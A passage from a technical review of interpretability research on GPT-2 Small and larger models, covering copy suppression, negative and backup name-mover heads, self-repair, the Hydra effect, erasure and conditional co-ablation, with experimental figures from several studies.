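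A more serious problem is that the ablation isn't very selective. When McDougall and colleagues applied it to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, none scored as high as head 10.7, but many scored over 50%. They ran one version that kept only suppression and another that also kept promotion of the attended token. Copying heads should also do well in the second version, since they too tend to attend to words the model already favours. Even so, if ordinary late heads can recover more than half of their effect in this test, we should compare head 10.7's 76.9% with their scores, not with zero.

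The preprint cites a more destructive test in response to this concern. The published text refers instead to ongoing experiments, although its appendix reports the same test. The test addresses a gap in the main ablation, which keeps the head's original attention weights. The score of 95.2% shows that the head's effect comes from words the model is predicting, but not what determines how strongly the head attends to each of them.

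McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention score for each token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction. They left the OV circuit unchanged, so the result, 25%, is best compared with the earlier 95.2%. The worst failures often involved proper nouns and similar words. The real head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the rebuilt version did.

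They then made two adjustments, which together raised the score to 61%. The first let the query use the unembedding directions of all related forms of a token, as semantic suppression would suggest. The second fitted a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary, using text separate from the test data. It adds about 100,000 fitted numbers, so it describes which tokens receive more attention without explaining why. The remaining gap means that the head's query depends on something besides the unembedding directions of predicted words.

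### Does the head have other roles?

McDougall and colleagues draw two conclusions from the 61% that are hard to reconcile. They write that the head has other important functions, but they also suspect that the failures are cases of copy suppression that their rebuilt attention didn't detect. To support the second view, they looked at the 57 predictions out of 6,000 where the KL divergence was still at least 0.1. In 39 of them, the head attended most to a capitalised word, a much higher share than such words have in ordinary text. This is consistent with the head suppressing names more strongly than the rebuilt version allows, but it provides little evidence about the thousands of smaller errors.

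A head with a single role would be unusual in GPT-2 Small. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained networks that rewrite an attention layer's output as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. They inspected the ten features most associated with each of the model's 144 heads. All ten features were related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two things.

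The same study supports copy suppression as one function of head 10.7. In layer 10, Kissane and colleagues found features that strongly lower the logit of a particular token and are activated by earlier occurrences of that token. Head 10.7 contributed most to these features. This evidence is useful because the method starts from patterns in activations rather than a hypothesis about the head, although two of the researchers, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, had also worked on the copy-suppression paper. The learned features are probably incomplete. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of late attention layers with their reconstructions, the logit difference on the name task went up, and they suspect that features belonging to the negative name movers were missing.

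Elhelo and Geva found evidence in the weights that the five heads that promote or suppress names on the name task also have other roles. Each head passed the study's threshold for many other relations between words. But the method examines only the OV circuit, so it shows what a head would write if it attended to a given word, which it may seldom do. Head 8.11's weights, for instance, imply that it copies 88% of names. When Elhelo and Geva ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promoted the name in only 23% of cases, compared with 92% when the prompt consisted of names paired with themselves.

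## What do these heads read from earlier heads?

In ordinary text, head 10.7's attention depends on more than the unembedding directions of the words that the model predicts. The name task is a good place to look for what else it depends on, because we know which heads make the prediction there. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 write their output at the final "to", one layer before 10.7 computes its query at the same position.

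The name movers' output can affect 10.7's attention to "Mary" only through the query at "to". GPT-2 moves information only forwards through the text, so what they write at "to" cannot reach the key or value at the earlier word "Mary".

### The signal from the name movers

McDougall and colleagues tested how much the name movers cause the negative heads to attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John". They ran GPT-2 Small on name-task sentences, but in the negative heads' input they replaced the name movers' output with what the name movers produce on a sentence about three unrelated people. They then subtracted each negative head's attention weight on the first "John" from its weight on "Mary". Both heads normally attend more to "Mary", but after the replacement the average difference was only 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10.

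The experiment shows that the name movers' output determines which of the two names a negative head prefers. This is narrower than their conclusion that the name movers entirely control the negative heads on this task. The gap is the difference in attention between the two names, so it would also be close to zero if a head attended strongly to both, or to neither. The result also helps to interpret the finding in *Weights Read and Write Features* that 11.10's attention to "Mary" depends on S-inhibition head 8.6. If 8.6 had a large direct influence on 11.10, some preference for "Mary" should have remained after the replacement, so most of its influence probably runs through the name movers.

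In a second experiment, McDougall and colleagues copied the residual stream just before a negative head, added different multiples of head 9.9's output to the copy, and computed the negative head's query from the copy. They left the rest of the model unchanged. The negative heads' attention score for "Mary" rose as the multiple increased. This held whether they added the vector before or after layer norm, and whether or not they kept layer norm's divisor fixed.

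The weights show the same relationship for other names. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, McDougall and colleagues computed the table

M = E W_V W_O W_Q′ W_K′ᵀ Eᵀ

where W_V and W_O belong to the name mover, W_Q′ and W_K′ belong to the later head, and E holds the effective embeddings. Each entry is the score that the later head would give to one name if the name mover had just copied another. GPT-2 has 141 names that are single tokens. The researchers ranked each name's score with itself among the 141 entries in its column and took the median rank. A median near 1 means that the later head attends to whichever name the name mover copied, and a median near 141 means that it avoids that name.

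Negative heads attend more to the copied name, and backup heads attend less to it. A general similarity between the vectors can't explain this, because the same name-mover output has opposite effects on the two groups. However, the test is idealised because it assumes that the name mover attends to a single name and that the position of that name holds no information from its context.

Ahmad and colleagues compared queries, keys and values as routes by which name movers 9.6 and 9.9 could affect later heads. For ten heads in layers 10 and 11, they measured how strongly each head's contribution to the answer changes when the output of 9.6 and 9.9 changes. They then calculated how well the directions in which the two name movers write line up with each head's query, key and value weights. Alignment with the query weights had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured responses, compared with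 −0.25 for keys and −0.26 for values. With only ten heads, the exact figures mean little, and the alignment measure ignores sign, so it can't predict whether a head will attend more or less. But the strong correlation is for the query, which is the route we would expect from the order of the text.

### The part outside the unembedding direction

In the simplest version of copy suppression, 10.7 would respond only to the part of a name mover's output that raises the logit of "Mary". If o is the name mover's output and û is a vector of length one along the unembedding direction of "Mary", we can write

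o = (o · û) û + o⊥

The first term is the parallel part, and the second, o⊥, is perpendicular to the unembedding direction.

To compare them, McDougall and colleagues looked at the difference between 10.7's attention scores for the two names,

Δs = x_to W_Q W_Kᵀ (x_Mary − x_John)ᵀ

The stream at "to" is a sum of component outputs, so Δs splits into one term per component. The largest terms came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, combined with the first MLP's output at the two names. When the researchers split these terms further, the perpendicular part of each name mover's output contributed slightly more than the parallel part.

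The unembedding direction may still matter more than any other single direction, because the parallel part lies along that one direction while the perpendicular part may be spread over the other 767. The parallel part also matters, since adding more of either part on its own in the scaling experiment raised the negative heads' attention score for "Mary".

Backup heads depend much less on the parallel part. Adding more of it to their queries didn't produce the fall in attention that 9.9's full output would suggest. In another experiment, McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and 10.7 and passed the resulting change to the queries of later heads, with or without its component along the unembedding direction of "Mary". Leaving out that component made little difference to what most backup heads contributed. Several later heads therefore use information in the perpendicular part.

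The same split appears in ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of predictions on which 10.7 helps most and kept only the part of the query along the attended token's unembedding direction. In many cases the head's attention to that token fell sharply. They then kept only the perpendicular part. Cases where the parallel part preserved little of the attention and the perpendicular part preserved nearly all of it were rare, though they would be expected if 10.7 sometimes attended to a token for a reason unrelated to its being predicted.

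Attention can depend heavily on both parts at once because of the softmax. Suppose each part adds 2 to a token's score, and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. The token's weight is e⁴/(e⁴ + 20) = 0.73 with both parts and e²/(e² + 20) = 0.27 with either part alone.

McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents, and nobody has identified it since. It can't be a signal that only marks the presence of a copied name, because that would raise the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally and cancel out in Δs. Whatever contributes to Δs must distinguish the two names. It could represent the identity of "Mary" in a form other than its unembedding direction, or it could represent the position of "Mary", which would matter for whether 10.7 tracks other heads' routing. The input-replacement experiment can't separate these explanations, because it replaced the name movers'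 whole output.

More generally, we should expect the unembedding direction to miss part of a signal between heads. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, studied connections between components in the middle layers of a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture. When he measured the sending component through the unembedding and the receiving component in its own layer's coordinates, connection strength had a correlation of −0.02 with what he was trying to predict. When he measured both in the receiving layer's coordinates, the correlation was 0.28. The link from the name movers to 10.7 is near the end of the network, where the unembedding is a better guide, so the loss there should be smaller. Still, to find out what 10.7 reads, we should start from its query and key weights instead of from the vocabulary.

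### Finding the directions that a head reads

The usual way to do this is to decompose the product of a head's query and key weights into singular vectors:

W_Q W_Kᵀ = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

In GPT-2 Small the sum has 64 terms. Each term pairs a direction uₖ on the query side with a direction vₖ on the key side and adds σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(xⱼ · vₖ) to the attention score before the division by √d_h. A high score can come from a few large terms or from many small ones.

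Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a few terms usually dominate the score. After they set aside the largest group of terms that together add nothing to it, typically 20 or fewer remained, and often just two or three. The pattern also held on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection, so it isn't specific to the name task.

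These directions make up a tiny part of the residual stream. When Franco and Crovella removed one head's signal to another, the edited stream usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original, but almost all the removals they tested made the model worse at the name task. Adding more of the signal made it better.

The number of terms depends on what the head has to match. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly uses one term, and S-inhibition head 8.6 uses about six. Head 3.0 uses many, because it has to recognise any token that occurs twice. Head 10.7 also has to recognise almost any token in the vocabulary, so it probably needs many terms too, at least for the part of its query that identifies the predicted word. Franco and Crovella traced signals backwards from the name movers, so their trace doesn't cover what 10.7 receives from the name movers.

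The signal one head passes to another can be very different from a predicted word, as the input to the name movers shows. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) decomposed the OV circuits of the S-inhibition heads in the same way and measured how well each piece aligns with the query-key weights of name mover 9.9. One piece of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Deleting a single such piece usually reduced 9.9's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

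They then replaced the output of S-inhibition head 8.10 with a vector along one of these directions and varied its length. At one end of the range, 9.9 avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other it avoided the second. The vector indicated a position and contained no information about the names themselves, since its direction came from the weights. The scaling experiment shows that the negative heads respond to something different in the name movers' output, the unembedding direction of "Mary", which identifies that word wherever it appears.

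The pointer is only part of the S-inhibition signal. When Merullo and colleagues swapped only the pointer's directions between sentences with different answers, the logit difference fell by 97.5% on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues later made the tracing more precise in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They treat each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate signal, and remove the most important candidates until the head's attention to a token falls below a threshold. On GPT-2 Small's name task, this reduced the average circuit from 639 connections to 154. Across their tasks, most of the signals they found used a single direction.

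Many of these signals also seem to have a meaning that can be described. One language model wrote a short description of each signal from the texts that activated it most, and another judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. For GPT-2 Small, 63% of 13,406 signals passed a statistical test of this. The test is easy to pass, since even a vague description can separate strong examples from random text, but the result suggests that most of the signals aren't noise.

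The signals between the same two heads can also differ from sentence to sentence. Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9's input depends on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that the researchers describe as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching feature at "to". When the correct name comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure, and its combined query signal points in a partly opposite direction.

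The unidentified part of head 10.7's input could contain several signals that the head uses in different sentences, because McDougall and colleagues' split combines everything outside the unembedding direction. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) describes a way to separate such signals. The researchers fit a weight between 0 and 1 to each singular direction in a model, with a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero, while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. They found that a single head can carry out several functions along different directions.

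When an attention score breaks down into only a few terms, that is also some evidence that the head uses a real feature. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that scores in a small artificial model were sparse in this way only when the text contained a feature the head responds to. In Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, the scores generally became sparser during training.

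### How one negative head affects the other

Because 10.7 writes against "Mary", less of that prediction remains by layer 11, and 11.10 has less to suppress.

On the name task, this effect seems to be large. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, head 11.10 lowers the logit difference by 0.80 when head 10.7 is missing but by only 0.03 when it is present. Head 11.10 can't affect 10.7, which runs first, so the adjustment must happen after 10.7, in 11.10 or other late components.

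Head 11.10 adjusts much more steeply than it would if it always removed the same share of the logit difference. On its own, it removes about a fifth, and the same share with 10.7 present would be about 0.62. A steep response is plausible because a small change in an attention score can greatly change the attention weight. But these figures come from a reduced circuit with many other heads ablated, so the full model may behave differently.

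McDougall and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect in ordinary text. Removing 10.7's influence on later components slightly raises the model's average loss, but the increase is about half as large if 11.10 still receives 10.7's normal output. Without that output, 11.10 probably suppresses a word that 10.7 has already suppressed. But restoring this one connection changed the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions surprisingly little, so the effect on loss may come from a limited set of predictions.

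Ahmad and colleagues examined the link by moving the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their normal values to their values on the same sentence with the two names swapped. They measured 11.10's contribution at each step. It first fell and then rose, and a straight line fitted it poorly (R² = 0.41). When they moved 10.7's output in the same way and in the same steps, the response became almost straight (R² = 0.97), and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. A negative slope means that 11.10 contributes less to the right answer as the name movers' signal for that answer gets stronger. The other late heads changed much less, with slopes between 0.73 and 1.08 times their earlier values.

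They conclude that 11.10 reads the name movers largely through 10.7. The irregular response supports this, because it disappeared when 10.7 could no longer respond freely. The fourfold increase in slope is harder to interpret, because three heads move together in the second experiment instead of two. The new slope therefore includes 11.10's response to 10.7 and doesn't measure the direct link from the name movers. The first slope is also uncertain, because the value in the paper's main table, −0.035, is not reliably different from zero.

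### Cancelling an output by reading it through the values

A later head can also oppose an earlier one by reading its output and writing a negative copy. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components free space in the residual stream by clearing information that later layers no longer need. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research.

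They measured how much of an earlier output b is still present in a vector a with the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means that b is fully present, and 0 means that nothing remains along its direction. For head 0.2, which is in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until it dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2 (the third layer). Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to 0.2's output, and together they removed about 91% of it.

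Janiak and colleagues tested whether these six heads were responding to head 0.2 by subtracting head 0.2's output from the input to their values, leaving their queries and keys unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91. Most of the erasure therefore depends on the six heads reading head 0.2's output through their values, which is V-composition.

This mechanism differs from copy suppression in where the written vector comes from. If o is the earlier head's output, we can write the two roughly as

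copy suppression: a(o) v_Mary
erasure: Σⱼ aⱼ oⱼ W_V W_O ≈ −o

In copy suppression, the name mover's output changes the attention weight a, but the vector v_Mary comes from the earlier position of "Mary". In erasure, the earlier head's output supplies the content that later heads write. An erasing head can therefore remove information unrelated to any word in the text, whereas a copy-suppression head must attend to an earlier occurrence of the word or a related form. A copy-suppression head also leaves most of the name mover's output in place, since it writes mainly against the predicted word and its related forms.

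Attention heads move information between positions, so later heads can erase an earlier head's output at one position only if they attend to that position or to others with a similar output. Head 0.2's output is probably similar across positions, because its apparent effect on certain predictions hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text.

The two mechanisms can look alike in a table of direct effects. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L predicts "bottom", and head 0.2 appears to favour "bottom" over "top". It appears to do so just as strongly when its input comes from any of 300 unrelated texts, so it can't be using the sentence to choose the word. Across ordinary text, the six erasing heads cancel about 61% of 0.2's apparent effect on the gap between the model's top two predictions. A researcher who looked only at direct effects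 could mistake the erasing heads for heads that suppress "bottom". Telling the two mechanisms apart requires changing the earlier head's output separately in the later head's queries and in its values.

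## Why does removing a copying head do so little damage?

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 Small, the logit difference fell by only about 5%. This surprised them, because the name movers contribute most of the model's preference for "Mary". With the name movers removed, they searched again for heads that directly affect the answer and found that other heads had changed. The negative name movers reduced the preference for "Mary" less than before, and head 10.7 even increased it. Several heads that had contributed little before became the main source of the preference.

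To measure these changes, Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) zero-ablated the name movers on sentences from a single template and added up the direct effects of three groups of heads on the logit difference.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
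| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The parts of the model that aren't attention heads supply the remaining 0.2 to 0.3 in each column. The logit difference fell by 11% here and by 5% in the other study, but the two studies used different ablations and sentences. In both, other components made up for most of what the name movers had contributed. The eight backup heads provided slightly less than half of this compensation, and the remaining heads, including both negative name movers, provided the rest.

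### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda call this compensation self-repair, and measure it as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. If the head's direct effect after ablation is zero, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. With resample ablation, the new direct effect is roughly zero because a head's output on unrelated text rarely favours the same token.

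If we use the logit difference instead of a single logit, the table gives −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, so later changes restored about 89% of the name movers' direct effect.

The result can also be negative. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.8, later components must have relied on information from the head and do worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage. Since the measure gives only a net figure, a value near zero could mean that nothing downstream changed or that repair and breakage cancelled out. The measure is also of little use for components such as the S-inhibition heads, which have little direct effect to restore.

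### Nothing left to suppress

Copy suppression produces self-repair without any mechanism for detecting damage. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", a negative head attends less to that name and subtracts less from its logit. Ahmad and colleagues stress that the head was already suppressing the name before the ablation.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the compensation comes from this release. For each attention head c downstream of the name movers, they recorded its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x_c, and after it, y_c. The head's share of self-repair is

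share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the downstream heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' figures, in which all the heads outside the backup group supplied about half of the compensation.

The 39% is a share of the net change across heads, so a head whose contribution falls after the ablation makes the denominator smaller and every other head's share larger. McDougall and colleagues attribute the 39% almost entirely to copy suppression, but the negative heads also respond to an unidentified part of the name movers' output that lies outside the unembedding direction of "Mary". The figure is therefore a good estimate of what the two heads contribute on this task, but it is less certain how much the simplest version of copy suppression explains.

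Suppression alone could change the sign of head 10.7's contribution, even if the head has not started copying. The logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and a suppressing head that attends to both names lowers both logits. If head 10.7 now lowers "John" more than "Mary", its contribution is positive.

McDougall and colleagues also found a head in Stanford's retrained version of GPT-2 Small that suppresses the right name less once the name movers are removed. Unlike heads 10.7 and 11.10, it normally attends equally to the right name and to the second mention of the wrong one, so the drop in suppression doesn't depend on one particular attention pattern.

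### Backup heads

Backup heads respond to the name movers in the opposite way, by attending less to a name once it has been copied.

| | Attention to "Mary" when name movers copy it | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Change when name movers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Higher | Lowers its logit | Attends less, suppresses less |
| Backup head | Lower | Raises its logit | Attends more, copies more |

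Both responses raise the logit difference, so an experimenter who looks only at the model's answer can't tell them apart. Head 10.6 is a backup head, and Gong and colleagues found that its direct effect on the logit difference tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers.

The description in the table doesn't fit every head with that name. Wang and colleagues ranked heads by their direct effect after the knockout, set aside those already in another group, and kept the eight above a 2% threshold, which they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly copies it, and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

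Two of these heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be responding to the knockout. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0, so they never receive a name mover's output and their own output doesn't change. They could be included because Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown.

Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when nothing has been ablated, so these heads do more than replace ones that fail. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, skipping everything in between, the backup heads began to copy names. This suggests that name movers and backup heads respond to the same cue, and that the backup heads copy less on the name task because earlier heads have already done the copying.

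Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters to the answer. They removed the name movers but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. The response also grows gradually. As Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, the damage from removing a backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10.

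### The Hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs in a larger model and on a different task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole layer of attention heads with its output on other prompts, then measured how each later layer's direct effect on the model's favoured token changed.

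When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 promoted the favoured token much more strongly, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many late MLP layers normally lower the favoured token's logit, which the researchers call erasure, and these layers lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two effects together reversed about 70% of the drop in the token's logit.

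The source of the compensation depends on the depth of the ablated layer. When that layer was early, most of the compensation came from later attention layers. When it was layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from MLPs that erased less. So at that depth, the apparent repair is mostly reduced opposition, as with the negative name movers. The response was also most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

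Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output even when nothing has been ablated. They saw this in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2.

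### Self-repair in ordinary text

Factual prompts and name-task sentences are narrow tests, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile. To focus on cases where a head matters, they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in all the model families they tested. Some of this self-repair came from layer norm rather than from changes in later heads or MLPs.

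On average the repair was partial, so ablating a head usually still lowered the right token's logit. In Pythia-410M, the loss of heads 20.6 and 22.11 was repaired on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. For head 20.14, which often has a large direct effect, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relationship between that effect and the damage from ablating the head. On some tokens the repair was larger than the original direct effect, so the model predicted the right token better without the head. They conclude that no simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", fits the data.

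Rushing and Nanda also traced MLP erasure to individual neurons. Removing a head can also remove a later neuron's opposition to it, which they call anti-erasure. In Pythia-160M, they ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP, and for each token picked out the neuron in that MLP that compensated most. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards, even though the MLP as a whole usually favoured the right token.

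A few neurons can make up for much of a removed head's effect. In Llama-7B, the most active of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons that compensate vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

Selecting the neurons with the largest increases exaggerates this concentration, because decreases elsewhere can cancel those increases. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the final layer's neurons change by small amounts that largely cancel, and they warn that the largest contributions can add up to more than the total. This selection also favours neurons that started low. The evidence that some neurons relax when a head is removed is strong, but it doesn't show that a small group of neurons accounts for most of the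 layer's response.

### Finding backups after the name movers are gone

A backup head has little effect while the name movers are working, so the usual method of ablating one head at a time tends to miss it. Gong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple formula in which the combined contribution to the logits is

[q + (1 − q)b] w

Here w is the vector of logit changes that favours the right answer, q is 1 if the name movers are present and 0 if they have been removed, and b is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it has been removed. While q is 1, b is multiplied by zero, so removing the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero, just as they would be for a head that has nothing to do with the task. When q is 0, the backup supplies the whole contribution.

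Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head's importance twice. Let z be the model's normal logits, z_u the logits without head u, z_S the logits without the name movers, and z_Su the logits without either. A head's score is

score(u) = E(z_S − z_Su) − E(z − z_u)

where E measures the size of a change in the logits. For one sentence it is

E(v) = Σₜ P(t)(vₜ − v̄)²

where P holds the intact model's probabilities and v̄ is the average of v weighted by them. The method averages this over sentences. Changes to likely tokens count more, and adding the same constant to every logit counts for nothing. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, so a high score picks out heads that become more important once the name movers are gone.

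Gong and colleagues used the score to rank the other 141 heads in GPT-2 Small and checked the ranking against the eight backups. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Ablating one head at a time gave 0.60, and the best of the standard methods that use only the intact model gave 0.67. Measuring each head's importance only after removing the name movers gave 0.76, and taking the difference in importance before and after removing them gave 0.94.

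The result depends on which heads are removed first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of only 0.40.

Because backups are rare, an AUC of 0.94 still leaves many errors at the top of the list. Only four of the eight official backups ranked among the top eight heads. Some of the other four heads in the top eight may be real backups too, since the official list was never meant to be complete. Holding the top eight at their normal outputs after the name movers were removed also lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the official backups.

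Testing against these eight heads is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues chose them by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues made a second list based only on how heads behave in the intact model. It contains heads that attend to the right name and have copying weights but contribute little to the answer. Three of its five heads were among the original eight, and the AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.44 for single ablation.

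Other results weaken the case for removing heads to find backups. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers in the intact model, which gave an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by attention from the last word to the right name gave 0.96. So someone who knows which heads are the name movers, or what a name mover looks like, can detect the backups in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation should be most useful when nobody knows what the backups look like, but in 12 tests of that case, covering four groups of heads, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did.

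The method also isn't designed to find negative heads. When the name movers are gone, a head that suppresses their output has less to suppress, so removing it should matter less and give it a low score. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect does detect this kind of compensation, and in Gong and colleagues' comparison that ranking repeatedly placed head 10.7 in the top eight.

### Judging importance by ablation

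Researchers often measure how much a component matters by how much damage ablating it does. McGrath and colleagues expected this damage to be at least as large as the component's direct effect, since ablation should remove that effect and also disrupt later components that rely on the ablated one. For most prompts and layers, they found that the damage was smaller than the direct effect.

Removing a component can do little damage for very different reasons. Suppose one component writes x, a later one writes f in response, and the output is x + f. If the later component always cancels the first, so that f = −x, the output is zero with or without the first component. If f is zero while the first component works and equals the missing x once it is removed, the output is always x. Removing the first component changes nothing in either case, but in the second case that component normally produces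 the whole output. Measuring direct effects before and after the ablation can distinguish the two cases.

A component's importance also depends on which other components are still in place. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. An algorithm that removes components one at a time may therefore discard a backup because the name movers are still working, or a name mover because the backups can replace it.

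For the same reason, a circuit that explains the intact model can fail to predict what happens when part of it is removed. Gong and colleagues compared how much the logit difference changes when the name movers are removed from the full model and from a circuit. For a circuit without backups, the two changes differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads resulted in a gap of 0.50.

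Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for much of this work. A search for a circuit only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head that loses half of its apparent effect to self-repair will usually still stand out. The risk is greater on narrow tasks, where repair can be almost complete, and for borderline components, since some heads are repaired much more than others. On the name task, for example, a researcher who judged the name movers only by the 5% drop would conclude that they hardly matter.

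An ablation can also put the model into a state that no real text would produce, and some of the apparent repair may be a side effect of that state. To limit this, Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding layer norm's divisor fixed, or using path patching to change one route at a time.

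## Do later components react to damage or oppose all along?

After an experimenter removes GPT-2 Small's name movers, later heads contribute more to the right answer. This could be reactive compensation, in which a later component detects the loss and makes up for it, or standing compensation, in which a later component always opposes an upstream signal, so the opposition disappears when the signal does. Copy suppression is an example of standing compensation.

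An ordinary ablation can't separate these explanations because it compares only two states, with and without the upstream component. A component that switches on after damage and one that responds steadily can show the same increase between those states. Telling them apart requires weakening the signal in steps. Ahmad and colleagues did this in four large models and then in GPT-2 Small, and concluded that compensation is active all along.

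### Weakening a signal in steps

In their main task, instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judged whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The researchers scored each model by its verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens (such as "True" and "true") minus the average logit of the wrong answer's. They kept only pairs the model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

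In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the total margin.

To weaken the signal gradually, they moved the core along the scale on which 1 is its normal activation, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is its activation on the partner statement. If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then dose λ sets it to

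a(λ) = m − (λ/2)(a′ − a)

By the same formula, an ordinary ablation that replaces the activation with a value v gives a dose of 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), which depends on the pair of statements as well as on v. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements. But the dose for a single pair can be very large when a and a′ are close together, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in these models. Resample ablation from a balanced set gives a dose near 1 if the donor statement has the same answer, and near −1 if it has the opposite answer.

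The same later component can therefore seem to compensate strongly with one donor and not at all with another. This may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair, but probably not all of it, since they also found that different neurons compensate on different tokens.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component contributes at each dose, using one intervention inside another.

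1. They set the core to dose λ on the original statement, let the rest of the model recompute, and recorded the verdict margin.
2. They set the core to the same dose on the partner statement and recorded the later component's activation.
3. They ran the original statement at dose λ again, this time giving the later component its activation from step 2.

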